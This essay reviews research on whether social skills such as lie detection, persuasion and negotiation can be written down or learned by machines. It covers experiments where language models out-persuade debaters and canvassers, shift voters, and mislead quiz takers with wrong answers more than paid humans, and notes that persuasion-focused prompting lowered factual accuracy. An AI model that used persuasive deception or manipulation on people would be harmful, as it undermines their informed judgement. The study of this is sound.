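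Apart from a remainder term, accuracy is the product of the three. Take three invented values, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Accuracy is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.19. If we teach the judge to weigh every cue perfectly, the last number becomes 1, but accuracy rises only to 0.21. If liars were twice as easy to read, the first number would double and accuracy would rise to 0.38. Hartwig and Bond found that judges' use of the cues matched the cues' value very closely, and that accuracy was limited mainly by how weak the signs of lying are.

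The research on judging lies is stronger evidence for claim 1 than the negotiation study. Observers in the negotiation study could say little about what they had learned. People who judge whether someone is lying readily explain how they do it, but their explanation is wrong. A lie detector based on interviews with them would have used a rule about eye contact and been less accurate than they are.

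It is also evidence against a strong form of claim 2, since Hartwig and Bond could list, with numbers, the cues that the judges used without knowing it. But some of these cues are impressions. Someone following a rule to distrust people who seem incompetent still has to decide who seems incompetent. The number of details in a statement is easier to measure, but it is a weaker guide to what the judges thought.

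Lying may involve more skill than detecting lies. In a later analysis, Bond and DePaulo concluded that judgements of deception depend more on the liar than on the judge. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, people more often believed liars who seemed credible than honest people who did not. But seeming credible need not be a skill, since earlier research had found that it can come from an unlearned trait, such as having a baby face.

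### Who will want whom

It is even less clear what a skilled person would know in courtship. Matchmaking companies ask customers about their personalities and preferences and claim to calculate who will suit whom. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, 2017) tested the underlying idea on 350 students who went speed-dating in 2005 and 2007. A week or two beforehand, the students answered a half-hour questionnaire on their personality, values, looks and ideal partner, among much else. Each then had about a dozen four-minute dates and rated every partner from 1 to 9 on liking, sexual attraction and willingness to meet again.

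The researchers split each rating into three parts. Suppose the average rating is 5. Clare is choosy and gives 4 on average, one below the mean, while Tom is popular and receives 7 on average, two above it. Knowing only this, we would expect Clare to give Tom 5 − 1 + 2 = 6. If she gives him 8, the extra 2 points are her particular desire for him, beyond her general level of desire and his general desirability. This particular desire, which a matchmaker is paid to predict, was the largest of the three parts in the data.

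The researchers then tried to predict each part from the questionnaires with random forests, a method that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each built from a random portion of the data. It can find combinations that nobody thought to look for, such as a trait that appeals only to people with low self-esteem. A score of 0% means the predictions are no better than giving everyone the average, and 100% means they are perfect. The models scored 4–18% for how much people desired others in general, 7–27% for how desirable others found them, and about −5% to 1% for particular desire. Most scores for particular desire were below zero, so the models usually did slightly worse than if they had ignored the questionnaires.

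The program's failure does not show that tacit knowledge about attraction resists modelling, because nobody in the study showed that they had such knowledge. To test for it, one could give the same questionnaires to experienced matchmakers or to the students' friends. There would be a skill that resisted modelling only if they could predict who would want whom and the program could not.

The other possibility is that the questionnaires lacked the necessary information. They did not record Tom's voice, or the joke he made in the second minute and whether Clare laughed. When Joel and colleagues applied the same method to what people reported straight after each date, such as how intelligent the partner seemed, it predicted 16–29% of particular desire. This shows that the method can find a pattern when there is one, but it reveals less about what the questionnaires missed, because the best predictor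 was a feeling of chemistry with the partner, which is close to desire itself.

Joel and colleagues leave open whether better questions, or many thousands of daters instead of a few hundred, would reveal effects too small to detect here. They lean towards thinking that attraction is more like an earthquake than a chemical reaction, and arises from events during the meeting that nobody could know in advance. The students were also similar in age and education. In a more varied group, it would be easy to predict that most 20-year-olds would rather date each other than a 40-year-old.

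The result bears more directly on claim 1. Joel and colleagues cite other research in which the qualities people said they wanted only weakly matched the qualities that attracted them when they met someone. A customer who fills in a matchmaker's form may therefore be mistaken about what attracts them, like the juror with a theory about eye contact.

### Manuals of seduction

People have long tried to write down how to win a lover. In *The Art of Love*, Ovid advised a man sitting next to a woman at the races to brush the dust from her lap, whether or not there was any. The instruction is explicit enough for anyone to follow, but whether the man is charming or a nuisance depends on judging if she would welcome his touch, and Ovid's instruction doesn't explain how to do that.

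Modern pick-up manuals go further and supply opening lines, stages of a conversation and signs of interest to look out for. Their writers claim that attraction follows rules and that a shy man can learn them. Their evidence is mostly their own success and that of their pupils. Even if these reports are honest, they are weak evidence, because a man who follows a manual also approaches many more women. Suppose that each approach has a 5% chance of leading to a date, whatever the man says. With two approaches he has about a 10% chance of getting at least one date, and with 20 he has a 64% chance. If he gets one, he will credit the method, even though it did not improve his chances with any one woman.

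A proper test would assign men at random to learn either the manual or something equally encouraging but without the techniques. Men in both groups would meet the same number of women, who would rate them without knowing which training they had received. Speed-dating would suit this test because it fixes the number of meetings and lets researchers separate a man's general desirability from one woman's particular taste. Without such a test, we cannot know from success stories whether the manuals have put a skill into words. Even if a manual passed, part of the effect might wear off as women came to recognise the lines.

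### A language model explains maths tutors

So far, the people putting a skill into words have been either those who had it or researchers with a great deal of data. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a large language model do this instead. They studied how a maths tutor should answer a child's mistake in an online chat. In one example, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child replies that Mike has ten left.

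An earlier research team interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step procedure. The tutor works out the type of error, picks a strategy and identifies the intention behind the strategy, choosing from a menu at each step. That team also collected several hundred real exchanges, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Cho and colleagues showed 320 of these exchanges to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It listed eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

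The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored maths and gave them different guidance before they each replied to five children's mistakes. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance given to the novices | Steps | Points below the experts |
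|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Procedure from interviews with experts | 3 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's list, written without seeing any exchanges | 9 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's list from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 3 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's list from the exchanges, at any length | 8 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight-step list scored about as high as the experts and significantly higher than every other group. They were 0.82 points closer to the experts on caring than the group with the experts' own procedure, but the two groups did not differ significantly on usefulness. The experts had mentioned encouragement in their interviews only as one option among many, while the model's list made it the second step and included an instruction to begin with it. About 60% of the replies from novices with this list opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% among novices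 whose list came from the model without the exchanges.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the model found tacit knowledge that the experts could not articulate. Another possible explanation is that the four experts didn't stress advice such as "praise the child's effort" because it seemed too obvious. When GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, general tips from a Georgia college's website on correcting students scored about the same overall as the eight-step list, though higher on caring and lower on usefulness. The list scored higher overall when the model could draw on all 420 available exchanges. But if a college had already published much of the advice, people can put it into words. The format probably mattered too. A menu of ten strategies is harder for a beginner to use than an instruction to start by praising the effort, and when the model had to keep to three steps, its advice helped novices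 no more than the experts' did.

The scoring is a larger worry. No child took part in the experiment, so nobody knows whether the replies would help anyone learn subtraction. GPT-4o both wrote the advice and marked the replies, although the findings were broadly similar when another company's model did the marking. Eight experienced tutors also marked a sample of replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. After reading a page of advice, people with no experience of tutoring maths scored as well as experts. Either a page is enough to explain most of the expertise, or the marks miss some of what experts do. The second seems more likely, because a cheerful opening is easier to recognise and reward than a well-chosen hint.

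The experiment weakens the case for claim 2, because a language model can now search a few hundred examples for what experts leave unsaid, which is much less work than the studies of lying took. A capable model seems to be necessary, because the replies of an older and weaker one, Claude 3 Haiku, did not improve when it used the lists it had produced. But the list falls well short of a sufficient set of rules. A novice told to "ask probing questions" still has to work out which question will help a child who thinks that four minus three is ten. The novices could use the advice because they already knew arithmetic and how to talk to children.

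Tutoring is also a favorable case for the method, because a child does not become harder to teach when the tutor has read that praise helps, and the chat record contains nearly everything that passed between them. Cho and colleagues say the method still needs testing in sales and negotiation. Companies already keep the records this would need, such as customer-support chats and logs of client meetings, but these are less complete than tutoring chats, and the customer may have read the list too.

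## Experiments on persuasion in text conversation

Researchers can also measure how much persuaders change people's opinions without explaining how they do it. If a machine and a skilled person argue the same case to similar strangers, and the machine changes their opinions more, then it has whatever the task requires, even if no one can put that into words. Some of the experiments also give evidence about what the task requires, though this is harder to establish.

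### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing language models with people who persuade for sport or for a living. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either a person or a model, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, because answers can shift between two ratings even when nobody argues. For example, if the control group's final average is 50 and the final average of those who talked to a debater is 58, the debater's effect is 8 percentage points (pp).

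The human persuaders came from four groups. The first consisted of 132 ordinary online workers. For the second, the researchers held a three-week tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the top tenth. The third consisted of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours each. The fourth consisted of 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. All except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

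| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own effect was nearly 13 percentage points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% in the human groups.

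An average can hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person, a debater, had an effect of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The researchers also could not detect any stable difference between elite debaters. With only about 18 conversations each, small differences would have gone unnoticed, but a rare personal gift for persuasion should have shown up.

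The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with the model Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, though people who have just given money may speak well of whoever persuaded them. Typing probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage because they normally talk, but the AI's lead was still large given that they were professional fundraisers.

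### Length, speed and the number of claims

The models had an obvious advantage in throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time. A debater needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas a model sent 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers removed this advantage from some of the models by telling them how long to make their messages, adjusting the target every day to keep the average close to the debaters', and delaying each reply by about a minute and a half. This reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp and eliminated its lead over the debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp and a margin of error of about 1.7 pp either way.

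The debaters in this comparison had just been coached. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had followed. They could look up how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Few people learning a social skill get feedback like this. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but they were only 1.0 pp more persuasive, which could easily be chance. The feedback may have been less useful than it sounds, because a stranger's opinion moves for many reasons and a debater can't learn much from one conversation's score about which of her sentences worked.

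Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, sorted by who or what did the persuading, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed the AI down, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well people felt understood fell by about 7.

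The fit is close, but it rests on only 13 averages, and nobody varied the number of claims on its own. The tie between the debaters and the slowed-down AI also fits the explanation rather badly. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, so they must have gone from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. If claims mattered as much for the debaters as the difference between the fast and the slow AI suggests, the debaters should have been about 3.5 pp less persuasive than the slowed-down AI.

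So the debaters may have chosen better claims, or persuaded partly by something other than facts. The AI may also have put more facts into its short messages than readers could take in. The researchers' analysis provides weak evidence of such a human advantage. With the slowed-down AI included, people were 1.4 percentage points ahead of the AI at the same number of claims, though this too could be chance (p = 0.07).

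Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who were given a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

### Telling a model how to persuade

The AI in the opinion experiments followed a written strategy of providing information. The researchers took this strategy from an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each model received one of eight prompts at random. Models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" had an effect of 8.34 percentage points. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 percentage points, the largest for any prompt.

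Two of the prompts did worse than one that simply said to be persuasive. One described moral reframing, presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values. The other described deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about someone's experiences and listens without judging. These methods seem to need the most feel for people. Either they do not work well on strangers by text, or the models were bad at them.

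In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which they relied mainly on facts, which makes the models' clumsiness a less likely explanation. The evidence is fairly weak, because the persuaders chose their own approach and people often describe their own methods wrongly, as the research on catching liars found.

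Experiments on voters also suggest that facts matter. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They told the chatbots to be positive, respectful and fact-focused, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reported that the bots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. When the researchers asked people how they would vote that day, about one in ten in Canada and Poland had switched, and about one in 25 in the United States.

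Bots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive. This tests the role of facts more directly than counting claims does, because the researchers deliberately removed the facts. Participants also knew, according to Nature Asia, that an AI would try to persuade them, so a chatbot can have an effect without passing for a person.

It is easy to instruct someone to provide evidence and be polite, but that leaves out a lot, including which evidence would answer a doubt somebody has just expressed. The coached debaters had read the AI's instructions and still could not match its results. This was mostly because they lacked its speed and its huge store of facts, neither of which is tacit knowledge.

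### Training a model on what worked

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive by post-training, without telling them what a persuasive reply looks like. They used two methods on open models, whose internal numbers anyone can change:

- They trained the models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 pp, which was not statistically significant.
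- They trained a separate model, called a reward model, on 56,283 other conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 pp to a starting effect of 7.3 pp.

The reward model made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. It helped large commercial models less, adding 0.63 pp on average. The ordinary post-training that companies do for other purposes can have a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers thought were equal in size differed by 3.5 pp in persuasiveness, while they estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 pp.

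The reward model is a good test of whether a machine can learn something about persuasion that nobody has written down. Its training data recorded what people said and how their opinions changed, but not why. Part of what it learned is easy to state, because the replies it chose contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. But across the different prompts, each extra claim was associated with only 0.30 pp more persuasion. If the same rate applies to the reward model, the extra claims explain about 0.35 pp of its 2.32 pp gain.

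The rate may not carry over from prompts to training. But if most of the gain came from something else, the reward model had learned to recognise good replies by features that the researchers had not identified. That would be a small example of a machine acquiring a persuasive skill without explicit modelling, although someone who studied the chosen and rejected replies might still find what separated them.

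The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers think the errors were more a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion, partly because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

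### Adapting to the person

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that giving models more information about their listeners made them only slightly more persuasive on political issues. They gave some models each participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and trained others with these details and nine more facts about the person, such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points without it, and no version added more than 1 point. If political persuasion depended on reading the listener, as the car buyer's gains in the earlier example depended on reading the seller, personalisation should have helped much more.

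Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a much larger benefit in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate either each other or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no such facts. Leaving aside ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, it raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Having the facts did not detectably help human opponents.

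The article originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this finding in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The estimated increase in the odds is now 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The true effect could therefore be very large or nearly zero, and the estimate is compatible with the small benefit in the much larger study. Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from treating a noisy estimate as precise.

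The debates also show that a model can sometimes persuade better than ordinary people without writing more than they do. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. GPT-4 roughly tied with them when it had no personal facts about them, much as the slowed-down AI later tied with the debaters, but it beat them when it had those facts.

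Other research on personalisation is mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions an experiment in which messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes worked no better on average than one good general message. It also mentions conversations that addressed people's own conspiracy beliefs and reduced them by about 21%, although that figure alone does not show how much the tailoring contributed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results differ because experimenters use personal information in different ways.

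If personalisation adds little, the most likely explanation is that most people respond similarly to the same political arguments. A perceptive persuader would then gain little from working out who she is talking to. Bargaining is different, because the right offer depends almost entirely on the other person's limit. However, these experiments measured only what a file of personal details adds to a conversation. Every model, with or without a file, could read and respond to what the person wrote, so the results do not show how persuasive the models would be if they could not adapt at all.

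### How much tacit skill the task needs

One possible explanation for the AI's success is that persuading strangers by text takes little tacit skill. A short written strategy worked better than methods that rely on intuition about people, knowing more about the listener helped only slightly, and the most persuasive groups were generally those that made the most claims. If so, the AI beat the debaters at a task that is more like looking up information quickly than charming people.

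The alternative is that the models have acquired as much tacit skill as elite debaters. The models and debaters were equally persuasive at the same length and speed. If the models can judge when to concede a point, or how to raise an awkward fact without annoying a stranger, they must have learned it from examples.

These readings are compatible, because a tie shows only that both sides have as much of the skill as is useful in the task. The elite debaters beat the ordinary workers by 3.6 pp (8.3 against 4.7), and part of that gap must come from their paid preparation, higher pay and choice of topics. Years of competitive debating therefore added at most about 3.6 pp here, while the AI gained 4.2 pp from writing more and faster. Skill seems to matter in this task, but not enormously, and the models have enough of it to match highly skilled people.

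These results are strong evidence against claim 3, that no machine can acquire the skill even by learning, at least for political argument by text. If the task needs tacit skill, the models have learned it, and if it needs hardly any, there was no barrier to begin with. The results are much weaker evidence about claim 2, that nobody can state sufficient rules. The written strategies were short and useful, but the models that followed them could already hold a conversation, and no one has put that ability into rules.

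The debaters succeeded with fewer than half as many claims, so they may have a skill that the models lack. If they do, it was not enough to beat a model that could write at full speed. A machine can make up for a missing skill within a single conversation, without needing a large audience. A fairer test of skill would give the debaters the same speed, for instance by letting them choose from paragraphs of facts that an AI had prepared. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but it also slowed the debaters down.

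### Fading effects, trust and speech

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 19-model study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vanguard reported that about a third remained after a month in the American election experiment. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants in their first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

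There was no sign that people's persuasion lasted longer than the AI's, as it might have if people built more rapport or if their slower messages gave listeners time to think. But the human effect was so small by the follow-up that the researchers could not have measured its rate of decay precisely.

The conditions also favoured long messages. Participants were paid to take part, and they read what they received. Outside an experiment, few people will spend 14 minutes on a stranger's political views, and a persuader who first has to get their attention may need skills that these experiments did not test. Nobody argued the other side during the conversations.

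Strangers in a study also had little reason to distrust their partner. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had presented it as politically biased. By contrast, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. People apparently object more to political bias in a chatbot than to the fact that it is a chatbot. Doctors and friends often start with trust that a chatbot would have to earn, and the experiments with strangers do not measure how much that trust adds to persuasion.

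There is less evidence on speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that spoken conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 65% as much as conversations with another person. That model is now old, and the comparison cannot show whether its voice or its arguments made it less persuasive. A person's voice and face may also add less than we tend to think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite one study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text, and another in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But they did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who may depend more than debaters on timing, presence and a relationship with the other person.

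## Experiments on negotiation, deception and romantic trust

Knowing more facts helps less when the result depends on what the other person privately wants. A car buyer can know everything about the car and still overpay because he misjudged the seller. Bargaining, lying and winning someone's affection are therefore harder tests for machines than political argument, where the density of factual claims seemed to matter most.

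### Cicero's plans and Cicero's words

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at the same time. Players can support each other's units, so they need allies, but no promise is binding.

In 2022 a team at Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it separated deciding what to do from deciding what to say:

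1. A neural network that had learned from human games predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner adjusted these predictions for each player's self-interest and chose Cicero's best move in response.
3. The planner wrote down an intent, meaning the moves that Cicero planned to make and the moves it wanted from the player it was talking to. For the other player, it considered only moves he was likely to make, and picked the one that helped Cicero most.
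4. A language model turned the intent into a message. If the intent was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with an ally's help, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?"
5. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or gave away too much.

The second step accounts for the other player's hidden aims. Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, and the network has learned that people who write such messages withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. The planner multiplies each probability by *e*^(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is what the move is worth to England and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit. If λ is 1, withdrawing is worth 0 and attacking is worth 2, then withdrawing gets a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and attacking gets 0.2 × *e*², or about 1.48. The predicted chance of an attack is 1.48/2.28, or about 65%. If attacking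 gained England nothing, the chance would stay at 20%. Each player's best move depends on what the others do, so the planner repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

During play, Cicero gave less weight to a promise the more the other player would gain by breaking it. It made no separate judgement about whether a message was a lie. Much as in the car sale, only part of the process was written down. Anyone can read the formula, but nobody wrote a rule for getting from England's words to the figure of 80%, a step the network learned from examples.

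The language model also learned from examples, including nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games. The players had not recorded what they meant by their messages, so the researchers used another model to label each one with the moves it seemed to propose. Experts judged sample messages in 126 game situations. When the language model was given the board but no intent, 83% of its messages were consistent with Cicero's plan and 29% were notably better than an average person's. When it was also given an intent, the figures were 93% and 37%.

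Cicero played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. The researchers did not tell its opponents that they were playing an AI in that particular game.

These results count against a broad version of claim 2, that nobody can state sufficient rules, because explicit variables handled a large part of the negotiation. They also count against claim 3, that no machine can acquire the skill even by learning, because Cicero learned the rest. But Cicero needed human examples. An earlier program had learned Diplomacy without conversation by playing against itself. It was superhuman in two-player versions but did badly in games with several people, because its play did not fit their norms and expectations. The researchers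 therefore penalised Cicero in training for straying too far from human play. Such norms resemble what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and Cicero picked up enough of them from records of people's games.

The score does not show how much Cicero's messages contributed. A player who calculates moves well may win with messages that are only clear and polite. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered only how its messages would affect moves in the current turn, not how they might affect a relationship later in the game. Its intents gave it little control over asking questions, explaining itself or choosing when to reveal something. It sometimes contradicted its own plans, and the researchers suspect that people overlooked this partly because each negotiation lasted only five minutes. Everyone typed, so no player could be given away by a hesitant voice.

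Diplomacy also suits a planning algorithm unusually well, because the legal moves are known and a computer can estimate what each is worth to each player. Two sisters dividing their mother's furniture have no fixed set of moves, and one of them may want the wardrobe for a reason she has never mentioned.

### Warm and dominant agents

Later language models can negotiate without a separate planner, and people can instruct them in ordinary language. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition, led by MIT researchers, in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained with each other. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised dominance. They examined warmth in a similar way and related both to the agents' results.

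Warmth was one of the most important influences on success. The researchers compare this with a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Programs that were never the first to betray did well. Dominance helped agents get more for themselves in the agreements they reached, but had no significant effect on the other outcomes.

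If a few sentences about manner can change how well an agent bargains, people can put at least some negotiating skill into words. But nobody assigned warmth at random, and an entrant who thought to tell an agent to be friendly may also have given it better advice about what to trade, a skill that negotiation courses teach separately from manner.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to people. Language models learn from human text, so an agent may give way to a friendly opponent because people in that text tend to do so. In that case the competition is indirect evidence about people. But an agent cannot feel flattered or humiliated, and it does not tell friends about a bad experience. Being domineering may therefore hurt a negotiator more with people than with programs.

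### A market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In a conversation of less than ten minutes, each employee told the language model Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then traded for a week in December 2025 without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods afterwards.

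The company ran four versions of the market at once, but carried out the deals from only one. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Each person's belongings and instructions to their agent were the same whichever model represented them.

In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. When researchers compared sales of the same item across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same person paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

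When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 difference probably overstates the effect of the buyer's model, which was $2.45 in the comparison of identical items. Some of the remaining difference may come from which goods were sold.

Telling an agent to be aggressive made little difference. It did not significantly raise the chance of selling or lower the price buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, which explained nearly all of the $6. This differs slightly from the competition, where dominance helped agents claim more. The results may differ because the competitors were trying to write the best instructions they could, while the employees were mostly stating a preference about manners. The market was also small, and its traders were volunteers who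 worked together.

Opus's advantage came from what the models had learned rather than from their instructions, which counts against claim 3. The result is weaker evidence for claim 2, because part of the advantage may be easy to state as advice, such as starting with a higher price. Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because several buyers bid it up. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

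The experiment also bears on claim 4, that a machine without the skill would be limited among people. Haiku's users lost money but hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had chosen by coin toss, a result at least that favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six. A poor negotiator may therefore achieve less and still keep its clients, just as the buyer who paid 8,500 for the car never learned that he could have had it for less.

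The agents also had to use a short typed interview to work out what their users wanted. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had judged his taste very well but lacked a fact his friends would have known.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

Negotiators may keep their limits to themselves without lying. To test deception directly, researchers have to know which statements are false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. The questions involved trivia, illusions and forecasts of events.

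Of the 888 people who took the quiz, 180 worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older version of Claude. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help them.

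| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right, so Claude's deception lowered its partners' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as human deception did. Claude also helped more than people did when it argued for the truth.

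People working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, so an honest persuader could raise accuracy by at most 30 points, while a deceiver could lower it by up to 70. Claude achieved about 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss. By this measure, honest persuasion was easier than deception, as we would expect when people can check an argument against what they already know.

In a second study, the model DeepSeek v3 was also better than people at arguing for wrong answers, but not significantly better at arguing for right ones. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers reused the human persuaders from the first study and did not randomly assign people between the two.

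Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. At the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but the lead fell by about one point per question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Once a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, she followed Claude's later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference, with people following the advice about 60% of the time either way. People seem to have trusted Claude more than humans at first, then lost that extra trust after they noticed it arguing for a wrong answer.

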